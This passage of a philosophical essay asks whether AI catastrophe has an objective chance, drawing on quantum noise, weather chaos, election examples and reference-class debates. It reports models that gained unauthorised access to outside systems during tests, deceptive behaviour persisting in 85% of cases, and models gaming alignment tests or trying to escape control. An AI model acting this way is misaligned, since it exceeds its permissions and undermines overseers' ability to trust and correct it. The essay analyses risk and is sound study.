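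The claim that *all* practical probabilities are quantum is harder to defend. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of π as a counterexample. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the bet is fair only if nobody chose that digit for its value, and that the choice depends on noise in somebody's neurons. This explains why such bets are fair on average, but de Finetti's guesser can give each possible digit a probability of 1/10 without knowing anything about neurons. Like Jaynes, the statistician William Briggs objects in *Comment On “Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse”* that unpredictability doesn't show that events lack causes. Neither objection affects the collision calculation. Whatever we call probability, air and water are full of randomness if the laws are indeterministic.

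### From molecules to the weather

In ordinary chaos, errors double at a steady rate. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives two days as the theoretical maximum doubling time for large weather systems. At that rate, an error of a billionth of a metre would grow to an error of 1,000 km in a storm's position after about 50 doublings, or 100 days. If errors doubled only every four days, it would take about 200 days.

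*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) distinguishes this from a more severe kind of unpredictability that the physicist Tim Palmer calls "the real butterfly effect". Moving air contains eddies of many sizes, and the small ones turn over fastest. Errors spread through the smallest eddies almost at once, then through successively larger ones. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) explains that errors can therefore reach the largest scale in a finite time, and that the doubling time for large-scale errors is only an upper limit.

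Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, asked whether the random motion of molecules could start this process with no other disturbance. In their simulations of air near the ground, eddies of width $\ell$ became random after

$$t = 3.4\,\varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which turbulence turns motion into heat, here 0.04 m²/s³. This gives about two seconds for an eddy 10 cm wide and 17 minutes for one 1 km wide. The strength of the molecular noise doesn't appear in the formula. Each halving of an eddy's width cuts its time to 63%, so the steps through ever smaller eddies add less and less to the total. In ordinary chaos, by contrast, a disturbance a thousand times smaller takes ten more doublings to have the same effect.

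The simulations used a simplified model because nobody can yet simulate the full equations for air this turbulent. Bandak and colleagues consider it an open question whether real fluids behave this way. If they do, and if Albrecht and Phillips are right about the source of molecular noise, quantum events could alter a kilometre-wide gust in less than half an hour.

Tiny differences take longer to affect larger weather systems. *When tiny convective spread affects a midlatitude jet* (2025) describes three stages by which tiny differences in rising, moist air spread until they affect the jet stream. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest disturbances in two physics-based models grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two.

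AI weather models are among the most accurate forecasters available, but they don't show this rapid growth of small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute its absence to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They compared four versions of an AI model called Pangu-Weather. The version that advances 24 hours at a time made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that advances one hour at a time, small errors grew quickly, much as they do in the real atmosphere, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only two days. A coarse model can therefore predict large patterns well even if the real atmosphere is as sensitive to small errors as physicists thought.

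Meteorologists still disagree about the exact limits of prediction, but even the slow estimate above was only 200 days. If physics is indeterministic, the path of a particular storm in 2030 is almost certainly still open. So Spiegelhalter's "negligible" seems wrong for the weather more than a few months ahead. It could still be right for the course of history, if the weather has little effect on it.

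### The 2028 election

An online debate that began in early 2024 used the 2028 US presidential election as its example. The question was whether an observer who knew everything about the present world except the outcomes of future quantum events could name the winner with more than 99.9% confidence.

Those who said no cited chaos. Within four years, tiny disturbances will have changed the weather and the genes of nearly every child under three. They may also have changed which pandemics start, which candidates fall ill and which assassins miss. Those who said yes replied that many large-scale patterns survive these changes. Human forecasters notice only the obvious ones, such as economic trends and polls, while the observer would notice them all.

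The statistics of large numbers support the second side. If 100 million people voted by tossing coins, the margin would typically be about 10,000 votes, or 0.01% of the total, whereas Joe Biden won the 2020 popular vote by about 4.5%. It is also unclear whether a stray quantum event would change even one vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, brains contain so much parallel redundancy that a change in one neuron's firing is unlikely to spread. One participant in the debate made a similar point about computer chips that resist radiation by running three copies of a circuit and using the majority output. If each copy fails independently once in 1,000 times, two or more fail together about three times in a million.

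So randomness matters only if it pushes many voters the same way or harms a candidate. Rain could do the first. Gomez, Hansford and Krause estimated in 2007 that each inch of rain above normal reduces turnout by about 0.9% of the voting-age population. Another participant applied this to Okaloosa County in Florida, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore in 2000 by 52,186 votes to 16,989. By this estimate, two inches of rain there would have cut Bush's lead by 634 votes, more than the 537 by which he won the state.

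The estimate assumes that rain keeps the same proportion of each party's supporters at home. The title of the 2007 paper, *The Republicans Should Pray for Rain*, suggests otherwise, so the storm might have helped Bush. Such storms are also rare. Only one of the 140 early-November days that the participant checked had more than two inches. If a storm like that would have changed one of the 59 elections held by then, its contribution is

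$$\frac{1}{140} \times \frac{1}{59} \approx 0.012\%.$$

It would take more than eight equally likely routes to reach 0.1%. Other candidates include different storm tracks across Florida and bad weather around the Great Lakes in the close election of 1976.

Randomness can also affect an election through what happens to one person. In July 2024 a gunman fired at Donald Trump from about 137 metres and hit his ear. At that distance, a crosswind of 2 or 3 m/s would move a bullet by roughly an inch. One of the sceptics answered that the wind in a given place is often quite predictable, and that Trump's death might not have changed who won in 2028. A candidate's illness could also change an election. People aged 75 have about a 3% risk of dying each year, but an observer who could see inside their bodies would foresee many of those deaths.

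The simplest argument for randomness is based on multiplying two cautious guesses. There is at least a 10% probability that the election will be close enough for accidents to decide it, and at least a 1% probability that different quantum events would then change the winner. The product is 0.1%, exactly the threshold. But this is an average, and the figure for 2028 could be far smaller if the observer already knows that the election won't be close.

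Another argument divides the uncertainty by source. Suppose forecasters expect an electoral-vote margin of zero, with a standard deviation of 76 votes. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent influences add up. If 90% of the variance comes from facts already fixed and 10% from randomness still to come, the two parts have standard deviations of about 72 and 24 votes.

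If the fixed facts give one candidate a 72-vote lead, the other wins only if the random part swings by at least three of its standard deviations in their favour. The probability of this is about 0.13%, just over the threshold. The fixed lead is small enough for the election to pass the test in about 70% of cases. Averaged over leads of every size, the random part reverses the result about 10% of the time.

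This shows how little randomness the threshold requires, but it isn't evidence that the election is random, because nobody has measured the 10% share of the variance. On balance, those who argued from chaos seem more likely to be right. People could also add randomness on purpose. For example, someone could use a quantum random-number generator to place a $1 million bet with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1 billion, and promise any winnings to a candidate. If $1 billion would raise that candidate's chance of victory from 50% to 100%, the plan alone would make the result 0.05% random.

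### People who have not been born yet

Four years is a short time compared with the rest of the century. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each had about an even chance of being born a girl. The probability that all three would be boys was therefore only

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

Which sperm fertilises an egg depends on minute differences in timing and movement. The shuffling of genes that produces sperm and eggs also involves single molecules in constant random motion. If a disturbance had altered the weather in 1875, before any of the three men was conceived, their parents would probably have had different children, even if those children were also boys.

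Individuals can matter within a few years too. Beau Biden died in 2015 of a brain cancer diagnosed in 2013, and his death contributed to his father's decision not to run for president in 2016. As of 2012, his death may have depended on mutations in a few cells.

However, changing the people doesn't necessarily change the outcome. A participant who doubted that elections are random argued that the winning side in the Second World War had such large material advantages that small disturbances could have changed whole campaigns but not the victor. This argument assumes a war between those sides, which Kahneman's example calls into question. The telephone also suggests that some developments don't depend on one person, since Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for one at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Together, these cases suggest that randomness has more influence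 over who holds power and when things happen than over whether a technology eventually appears.

How much this matters for AI catastrophe depends on when the catastrophe would happen. The people who will run AI companies and governments in 2030 are already alive, and many already hold those jobs. Anyone under 70 in 2100 will have been born after 2030. The LEAP experts' median estimates were 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, so if we take them at face value, more than half of the risk up to 2100 comes after 2050. By then, quantum events could have changed who most of the decision-makers are, but not whether a given training method produces systems with the goals its developers intended, if that is a fact about the method.

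### What near-determinism does to a chance

The arithmetic of the election also applies to catastrophe. Suppose that everything that makes AI catastrophe by 2100 more or less likely adds up to a score, and that the catastrophe happens if the final score exceeds 1. The score has two parts,

$$S = F + R,$$

where $F$ depends on facts already fixed and $R$ on quantum events still to come. Both parts follow bell curves with an average of 0. The variance of $F$ is 0.9 and that of $R$ is 0.1, so 10% of the total is still random.

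A forecaster who knows these curves, but not the value of $F$, should have a credence of

$$P(S > 1) \approx 0.159,$$

or about 16%. The present chance is different, because it depends on the actual value of $F$. If that value is $f$, the catastrophe happens only if $R$ exceeds $1 - f$, so the chance is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{f - 1}{\sqrt{0.1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the area to the left of $z$ under a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If $f$ is 0, in the middle of its range, the chance of catastrophe is only 0.08%. If $f$ is 0.8, the chance is 26%, and if $f$ is 1.6, it is 97%.

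The chance is below 5% when $f$ is below 0.48, and above 95% when $f$ is above 1.52. The next table gives the probability of each case for different amounts of randomness.

| Share of the variance still random | Chance below 5% | Chance between 5% and 95% | Chance above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1% | 0% | 15.9% |
| 1% | 79.9% | 8.0% | 12.1% |
| 10% | 69.3% | 25.2% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 40.9% | 59.0% | 0.1% |
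| 90% | 3.8% | 96.2% | 0% |

The forecaster's credence is 16% in every row, because the possible chances always average 16%. But when 10% of the variance is still random, there is only about a 4% probability that the chance lies within five percentage points of her credence. She can reasonably hold a credence of 16% while thinking that the chance is probably close to 0 or 1. Another forecaster with better information about $F$ might reasonably say 1% or 50%.

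In many-worlds quantum mechanics, the weights of the branches would take the place of these chances.

The table assumes bell curves and a single threshold between safe and catastrophic scores. If the two kinds of score alternated in narrow strips, like the colours on a roulette wheel, even 1% of the variance could be enough to make the chance nearly the same for every value of $F$. Nobody knows which row describes our world. The evidence from weather and births makes the first row unlikely if physics is indeterministic, but it doesn't distinguish well between 1% and 50%.

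The right row also changes with time. As quantum events happen, their effects become part of the fixed past, so $F$ accounts for more of the score and less of it remains random. Suppose that $f$ is 0.8 today, which makes the chance 26%, and that by 2090 only 1% of the original variance is still to come. If the events in between cancel out and leave $f$ at 0.8, the chance in 2090 will be about 2%, but if they raise $f$ to 1.2, it will be about 98%. Today's chance is the average of the possible chances in 2090, so the expected change is zero, but the chance will almost certainly move towards 0 or 1 as 2100 approaches.

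## Whether AI catastrophe meets the conditions for having a chance

If AI catastrophe is the sort of event that has a chance, physics may make that chance middling or very close to 0 or 1. An event could have a chance of exactly 7% even if nobody will ever be able to estimate it. Several critics of AI forecasts say that nobody can justify a number for AI catastrophe, and some conclude that any such number describes only the forecaster, but this doesn't follow without a further premise.

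### The missing reference class

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group of comparable cases called a reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Other people have proposed using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

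In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) found that the starting probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chooses and combines reference classes.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind", because no event has a single correct class. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI resembles past events far less than a Greek exit would have.

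Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* holds that a probability can describe something beyond the speaker's state of mind only if there is a collection of similar events from which to take a ratio. The London merchant John Graunt had such a collection in the parish records he used in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such collection, so the essay concludes that all their numbers are subjective.

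This follows only if every objective probability is a frequency. A radium atom's propensity to decay isn't a ratio in a collection, and neither is the probability that the best system's laws assign to its decay. One may reject both kinds of chance, but the essay doesn't argue against either.

The essay also cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability. Suppose a man's probability of dying this year depends on whether we class him as a smoker or as a marathon runner. A propensity theorist must decide which description fixes the physical setup, and a subjectivist must decide which should guide belief. Subjectivists can avoid the decision by requiring only coherence, but Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why anyone should rely on probabilities when deciding what to do.

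But if the problem affects every interpretation, it affects Graunt's children too. One of them might have had rich parents but lived in a parish with plague, and the 36% didn't settle her own risk. Hájek's argument therefore gives no special reason to deny a chance to AI catastrophe. His solution is to treat every probability as relative to a condition, so that the child has one probability of dying given her city and another given her parish. He concedes that this leaves open which one to act on. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that finite data could never verify that we had found a class so uniform that no further division would change the frequency.

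A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor say their objection is empirical and could in principle stop applying, so it counts against the published estimates. It counts against the existence of a chance only on a theory such as Hoefer's, which ties chances to stable patterns.

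A good record on other questions can't fill the gap either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell from the usual logarithmic scores which one is better. If the two forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, but hardly anyone makes that many either.

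### A die with three unseen faces

Lohn thinks ignorance dominates AI risk, and he illustrates this ignorance with a die that an observer has only partly seen. Of the three faces she has seen, one has a star and two are blank. She can be sure of only one star among the six faces, so her *Belief* in a star, in the mathematical theory that Lohn recommends, is 1/6. As many as four faces could have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers represents her ignorance. If she goes by the faces she has seen, she will put the probability at 1/3.

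None of this shows that the roll has no chance. If $k$ of the hidden faces have stars, the chance of a star is

$$\frac{1+k}{6},$$

which is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. The engraver has finished work, so one of these is the chance whatever the observer knows, and Belief and Plausibility are the lowest and highest values it could have. If she thinks each hidden face has a 1/3 probability of a star, she expects one more star, and the expected-chance rule gives 2/6, the same as Lohn's 1/3.

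But if the engraver hadn't yet decided what to put on the hidden faces, the roll would have an overall chance only if the engraver's decision had one. It would still have a chance given any particular engraving.

Lohn cites evidence that AI models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and an analysis in which they advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. These percentages resemble the frequencies from repeated rolls of a die. But experts don't know how far people will defer to AI in a real crisis, and the people concerned mostly haven't decided how far they will.

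He suggests that forecasters give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] correspond to a probability of 0.25, because in each a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe. The second forecaster has almost no evidence, which is worth telling a policymaker, but the chance of catastrophe could still be the same in both cases.

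Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% probability of hitting Earth in 2032. The real odds were either 0% or 100%, and further measurements settled the question. They think an analyst's 10% estimate for nuclear war within a decade instead mostly reflects how unsettled the future is. They compare a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI to the asteroid, because research might show that its "true risk" is zero.

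That phrase makes sense only if there is a fact about the risk, so Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept something like a chance here. Their contrast with nuclear war is weaker, because a question isn't necessarily open just because observers can't resolve it. If history is nearly deterministic, the chance of nuclear war may also be close to 0 or 1, even if nobody could collect enough information to find out why.

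### Evidence that fits both sides

A more technical argument, from an online debate, is that even perfectly rational forecasters with unlimited computing power could disagree. Its proponent calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give roughly the same value on the available evidence. The proponent argues that probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are not canonical, because present evidence fits rival frameworks almost equally well.

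Suppose two forecasters are considering a high-risk model of AI development and a low-risk one. One starts with odds of 1:4 on the high-risk model (20%), and the other with odds of 4:1 (80%). By Bayes' theorem, each should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the high-risk model makes the evidence divided by how probable the low-risk model makes it. Both models predicted fast progress and no catastrophe so far, so the ratio is only 1.1:

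$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1.1 = 0.275, \qquad 4 \times 1.1 = 4.4.$$

These odds correspond to probabilities of about 22% and 81% for the high-risk model. If catastrophe has a probability of 60% under that model and 2% under the low-risk one, the forecasters' overall probabilities of catastrophe are about 15% and 49%.

Two careful forecasters can start with different odds. A common rule for ideal reasoners favours simple hypotheses by halving a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit it takes to write down. But as with best systems, simplicity depends on the language used. The two forecasters' odds differ by a factor of 16, or four halvings, so a difference of four bits is enough to explain the gap. That is less than it takes to pick out one letter of the alphabet. The number of bits needed to translate one framework into the other limits how far the forecasters can disagree.

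Weak evidence can add up. Fifty independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.1 in the same direction, would bring these forecasters to 97% and 99.8%. The proponent replies that people who disagree about AI also disagree about which way the evidence points. If a new model finds thousands of unknown software flaws, one forecaster may conclude that the system can break into anything, while the other may conclude that programmers can now repair the flaws. Their estimates would then move further apart in response to the same news.

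A commenter objected with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever struck. If its inhabitants saw one the size of the Moon heading straight for them, they would be crazy to call the probability of extinction unknowable. The proponent agreed about the meteor. The impact would be unprecedented, but the mechanism would be familiar from other moving bodies, so observations would make reasonable models converge. With AI, however, people disagree about the mechanism itself.

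The commenter also suggested that an ideal reasoner could simulate a million civilisations, atom by atom, as they built superintelligent AI. The proponent answered that computing power can't supply missing data. This seems too quick, because the two forecasters presumably accept the same physics, and their models of AI are rival guesses about what that physics leads to in a world like ours. An ideal reasoner could settle much of their dispute by calculation, as she could a dispute about a distant digit of π. She would still need a description of the present world and perhaps a probability distribution over its fine detail, but on Albert and Loewer's theory she could then calculate the chance.

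The argument is fairly convincing for people who can't run the simulation. It counts against Jaynes's hope that shared information will determine a single rational probability. But an objective chance doesn't depend on whether reasonable people could agree about it, so the argument doesn't show that AI catastrophe lacks one.

### How precise the event has to be

The same proponent argues that some definitions of catastrophe can't support a precise probability. If catastrophe means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, there must be a time after which humanity never recovers. We couldn't confirm this from any finite stretch of history, because recovery might always come later. A computer program that classified simulated futures after reading a finite part of each would therefore get some of them wrong.

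This is an obstacle to calculation, but a proposition can have a probability even if no finite observation could verify it. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability that it will at some point stop landing heads for good is zero, although nobody could ever observe that it had.

The LEAP panel's event avoids the problem because it has a threshold and a date, but the word "causes" is still vague. Suppose there is a 4% chance that AI plainly causes such a catastrophe, and a further 3% chance of a borderline case, such as a pandemic started by someone who got help from a chatbot but could have found the same help in a library. The chance is then 4% on a strict reading and 7% on a generous one. Neither reading is uniquely correct, but a forecast of 50% is wrong on both.

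A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay commented that it is also unclear what an estimate should assume about prevention. Astronomers can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such natural baseline because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable, partly to satisfy customers who want products that do as they ask. A forecaster has to say whether her estimate allows for efforts to prevent the catastrophe. If it does, it can't also measure how likely the catastrophe would be without them.

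### Which parts could have chances

AI catastrophe would depend on how AI systems behave each time people use them, on political decisions, and on technical facts that are already settled. The case for assigning an objective chance is stronger for some of these than for others.

Repeated uses of an AI system are the most like coin tosses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found a fourth case among records the search had missed, then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious.

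The rate is about 1 in 47,000 by the first search and 1 in 120 million by the last. Both frequencies are correct, but neither helps much in predicting the next incident. All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In these tests, a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation. The rate among tests with that error must be higher than the rate among all the records, and a new model might behave differently in the same test. If the rate for one model in one kind of test proved stable, it could be an objective chance even on Hoefer's demanding theory.

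Political decisions are harder to assess. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites forecasts by users of the forecasting site Metaculus on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their combined forecast was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. These forecasts were informative about an event with no obvious reference class, but they don't show that the invasion had a 34% chance in December. The chance may have risen as Russia's leaders made up their minds, or they may have decided early and forecasters gradually found out.

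Some technical questions already have answers, such as whether an existing model has hidden goals. The question of whether a given training method reliably produces safe systems may also have an answer already, if nothing people do later can change it.

| Could it have a chance between 0 and 1? | Single-case propensities and Lewis's theory | Hoefer's theory | Albert and Loewer's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
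| An existing system makes a serious error on its next use | Yes, if physics leaves it open | Yes, if the error rate is stable | Yes |
| Governments ban some kinds of AI training by 2035 | Yes, if physics leaves it open | Probably not | Yes |
| An existing model has hidden goals | No | Only as one of many similar training runs | No, if the world's macrostate includes the model's stored numbers |

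The method of arbitrary functions could apply to the errors if small details decide which errors people catch. It is less likely to apply to the ban, which may depend on a few large facts about who is in power.

A forecast usually mixes all three kinds of question. Suppose a catastrophe would require that a training method fails, that governments let the resulting systems run essential services, and that a serious error then gets past every safeguard. A forecaster's probabilities for these are 30%, 50% and 10%, each given the ones before. Her credence in the catastrophe is

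$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.015.$$

If the method works, the chance of this catastrophe is 0. If it fails, and the other two numbers are chances, the chance is 5%. If the governments' decision doesn't have an objective chance, as Hoefer would probably say, the catastrophe doesn't have one either, although there could still be a 10% chance of it once the systems are running. Her 1.5% is a reasonable credence, but it isn't the chance on any of these views.

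### What "low risk" can mean

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as "low". The company had previously rated it "very low", and said that the evidence could still plausibly support that rating. Its case consists mostly of verbal judgements. For example, Anthropic considers models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment "very unlikely". If such misalignment exists, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that people would prevent it from causing catastrophic harm.

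Whether a trained model already has such misalignment is a settled fact, so "very unlikely" expresses a credence. The judgement about preventing harm concerns the future, so it could be an estimate of a chance.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

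Their reason affects what "low" means. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a model is misaligned, but gives even a misaligned model only a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, because it isn't very capable. Someone else thinks it only 0.2% likely that a much more capable model is misaligned, but gives it a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. Ignoring any risk from models that aren't misaligned, both have a credence of

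$$0.5 \times 0.002 = 0.002 \times 0.5 = 0.001.$$

The first person thinks the chance is low whatever the model's goals are. The second thinks the chance is probably 0 but could be 50%. METR's reasoning is more like the first person's, so its "low" is closer to a claim about a chance than a verdict based on alignment tests would be.

It is still a judgement on evidence, because nobody has measured the equivalent of the 0.2%. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. If a review would probably conclude that the risk is low whether or not it is, that conclusion has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should change a reader's mind only slightly. Cotra (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole field in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She says researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would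 try to escape or overturn human control, and that a model that does well on alignment tests may just have learned to game them.

### What a forecaster can be right about without a chance

The Cosmos Institute essay asks what outcome would show that a 30% forecast of doom was wrong. No outcome would, but the outcome does make some forecasts more accurate than others. A common measure is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If 2100 passes without an AI catastrophe, a forecaster who said 1% has an error of 0.0001 and one who said 50% has an error of 0.25. If the catastrophe happens, their errors are about 0.98 and 0.25. This comparison doesn't require the event to have had a chance, and a catastrophe that meets LEAP's threshold may leave many survivors who could make it.

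Forecasters can also be right or wrong about mechanisms. The Cosmos essay recommends testing claims about them, for example that a particular training method produces deceptive behaviour, that models beyond some level of ability will resist correction, or that misalignment learned on one task spreads to others. Experiments can refute each of these claims.

How far a piece of evidence should move a forecaster, given her other opinions, is also a matter of fact. The proponent of the argument about canonical probabilities suggests that people with rival views should agree in advance on a warning sign and on which way it ought to move them. In an example from *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, one person puts the probability of an AI existential catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. They agree that an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day would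 worry them more. The first had given such an attack a probability of 1% and would raise the probability of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second had given the attack 80% and would raise the probability of catastrophe only to 10.2%.

The first person's numbers don't fit together. If the attack has a probability of 1%, and catastrophe would have a probability of one in a thousand after it, then catastrophe already has a probability of at least

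$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. That person must either raise the present estimate at least tenfold or accept that the attack should take it no higher than one in 10,000.
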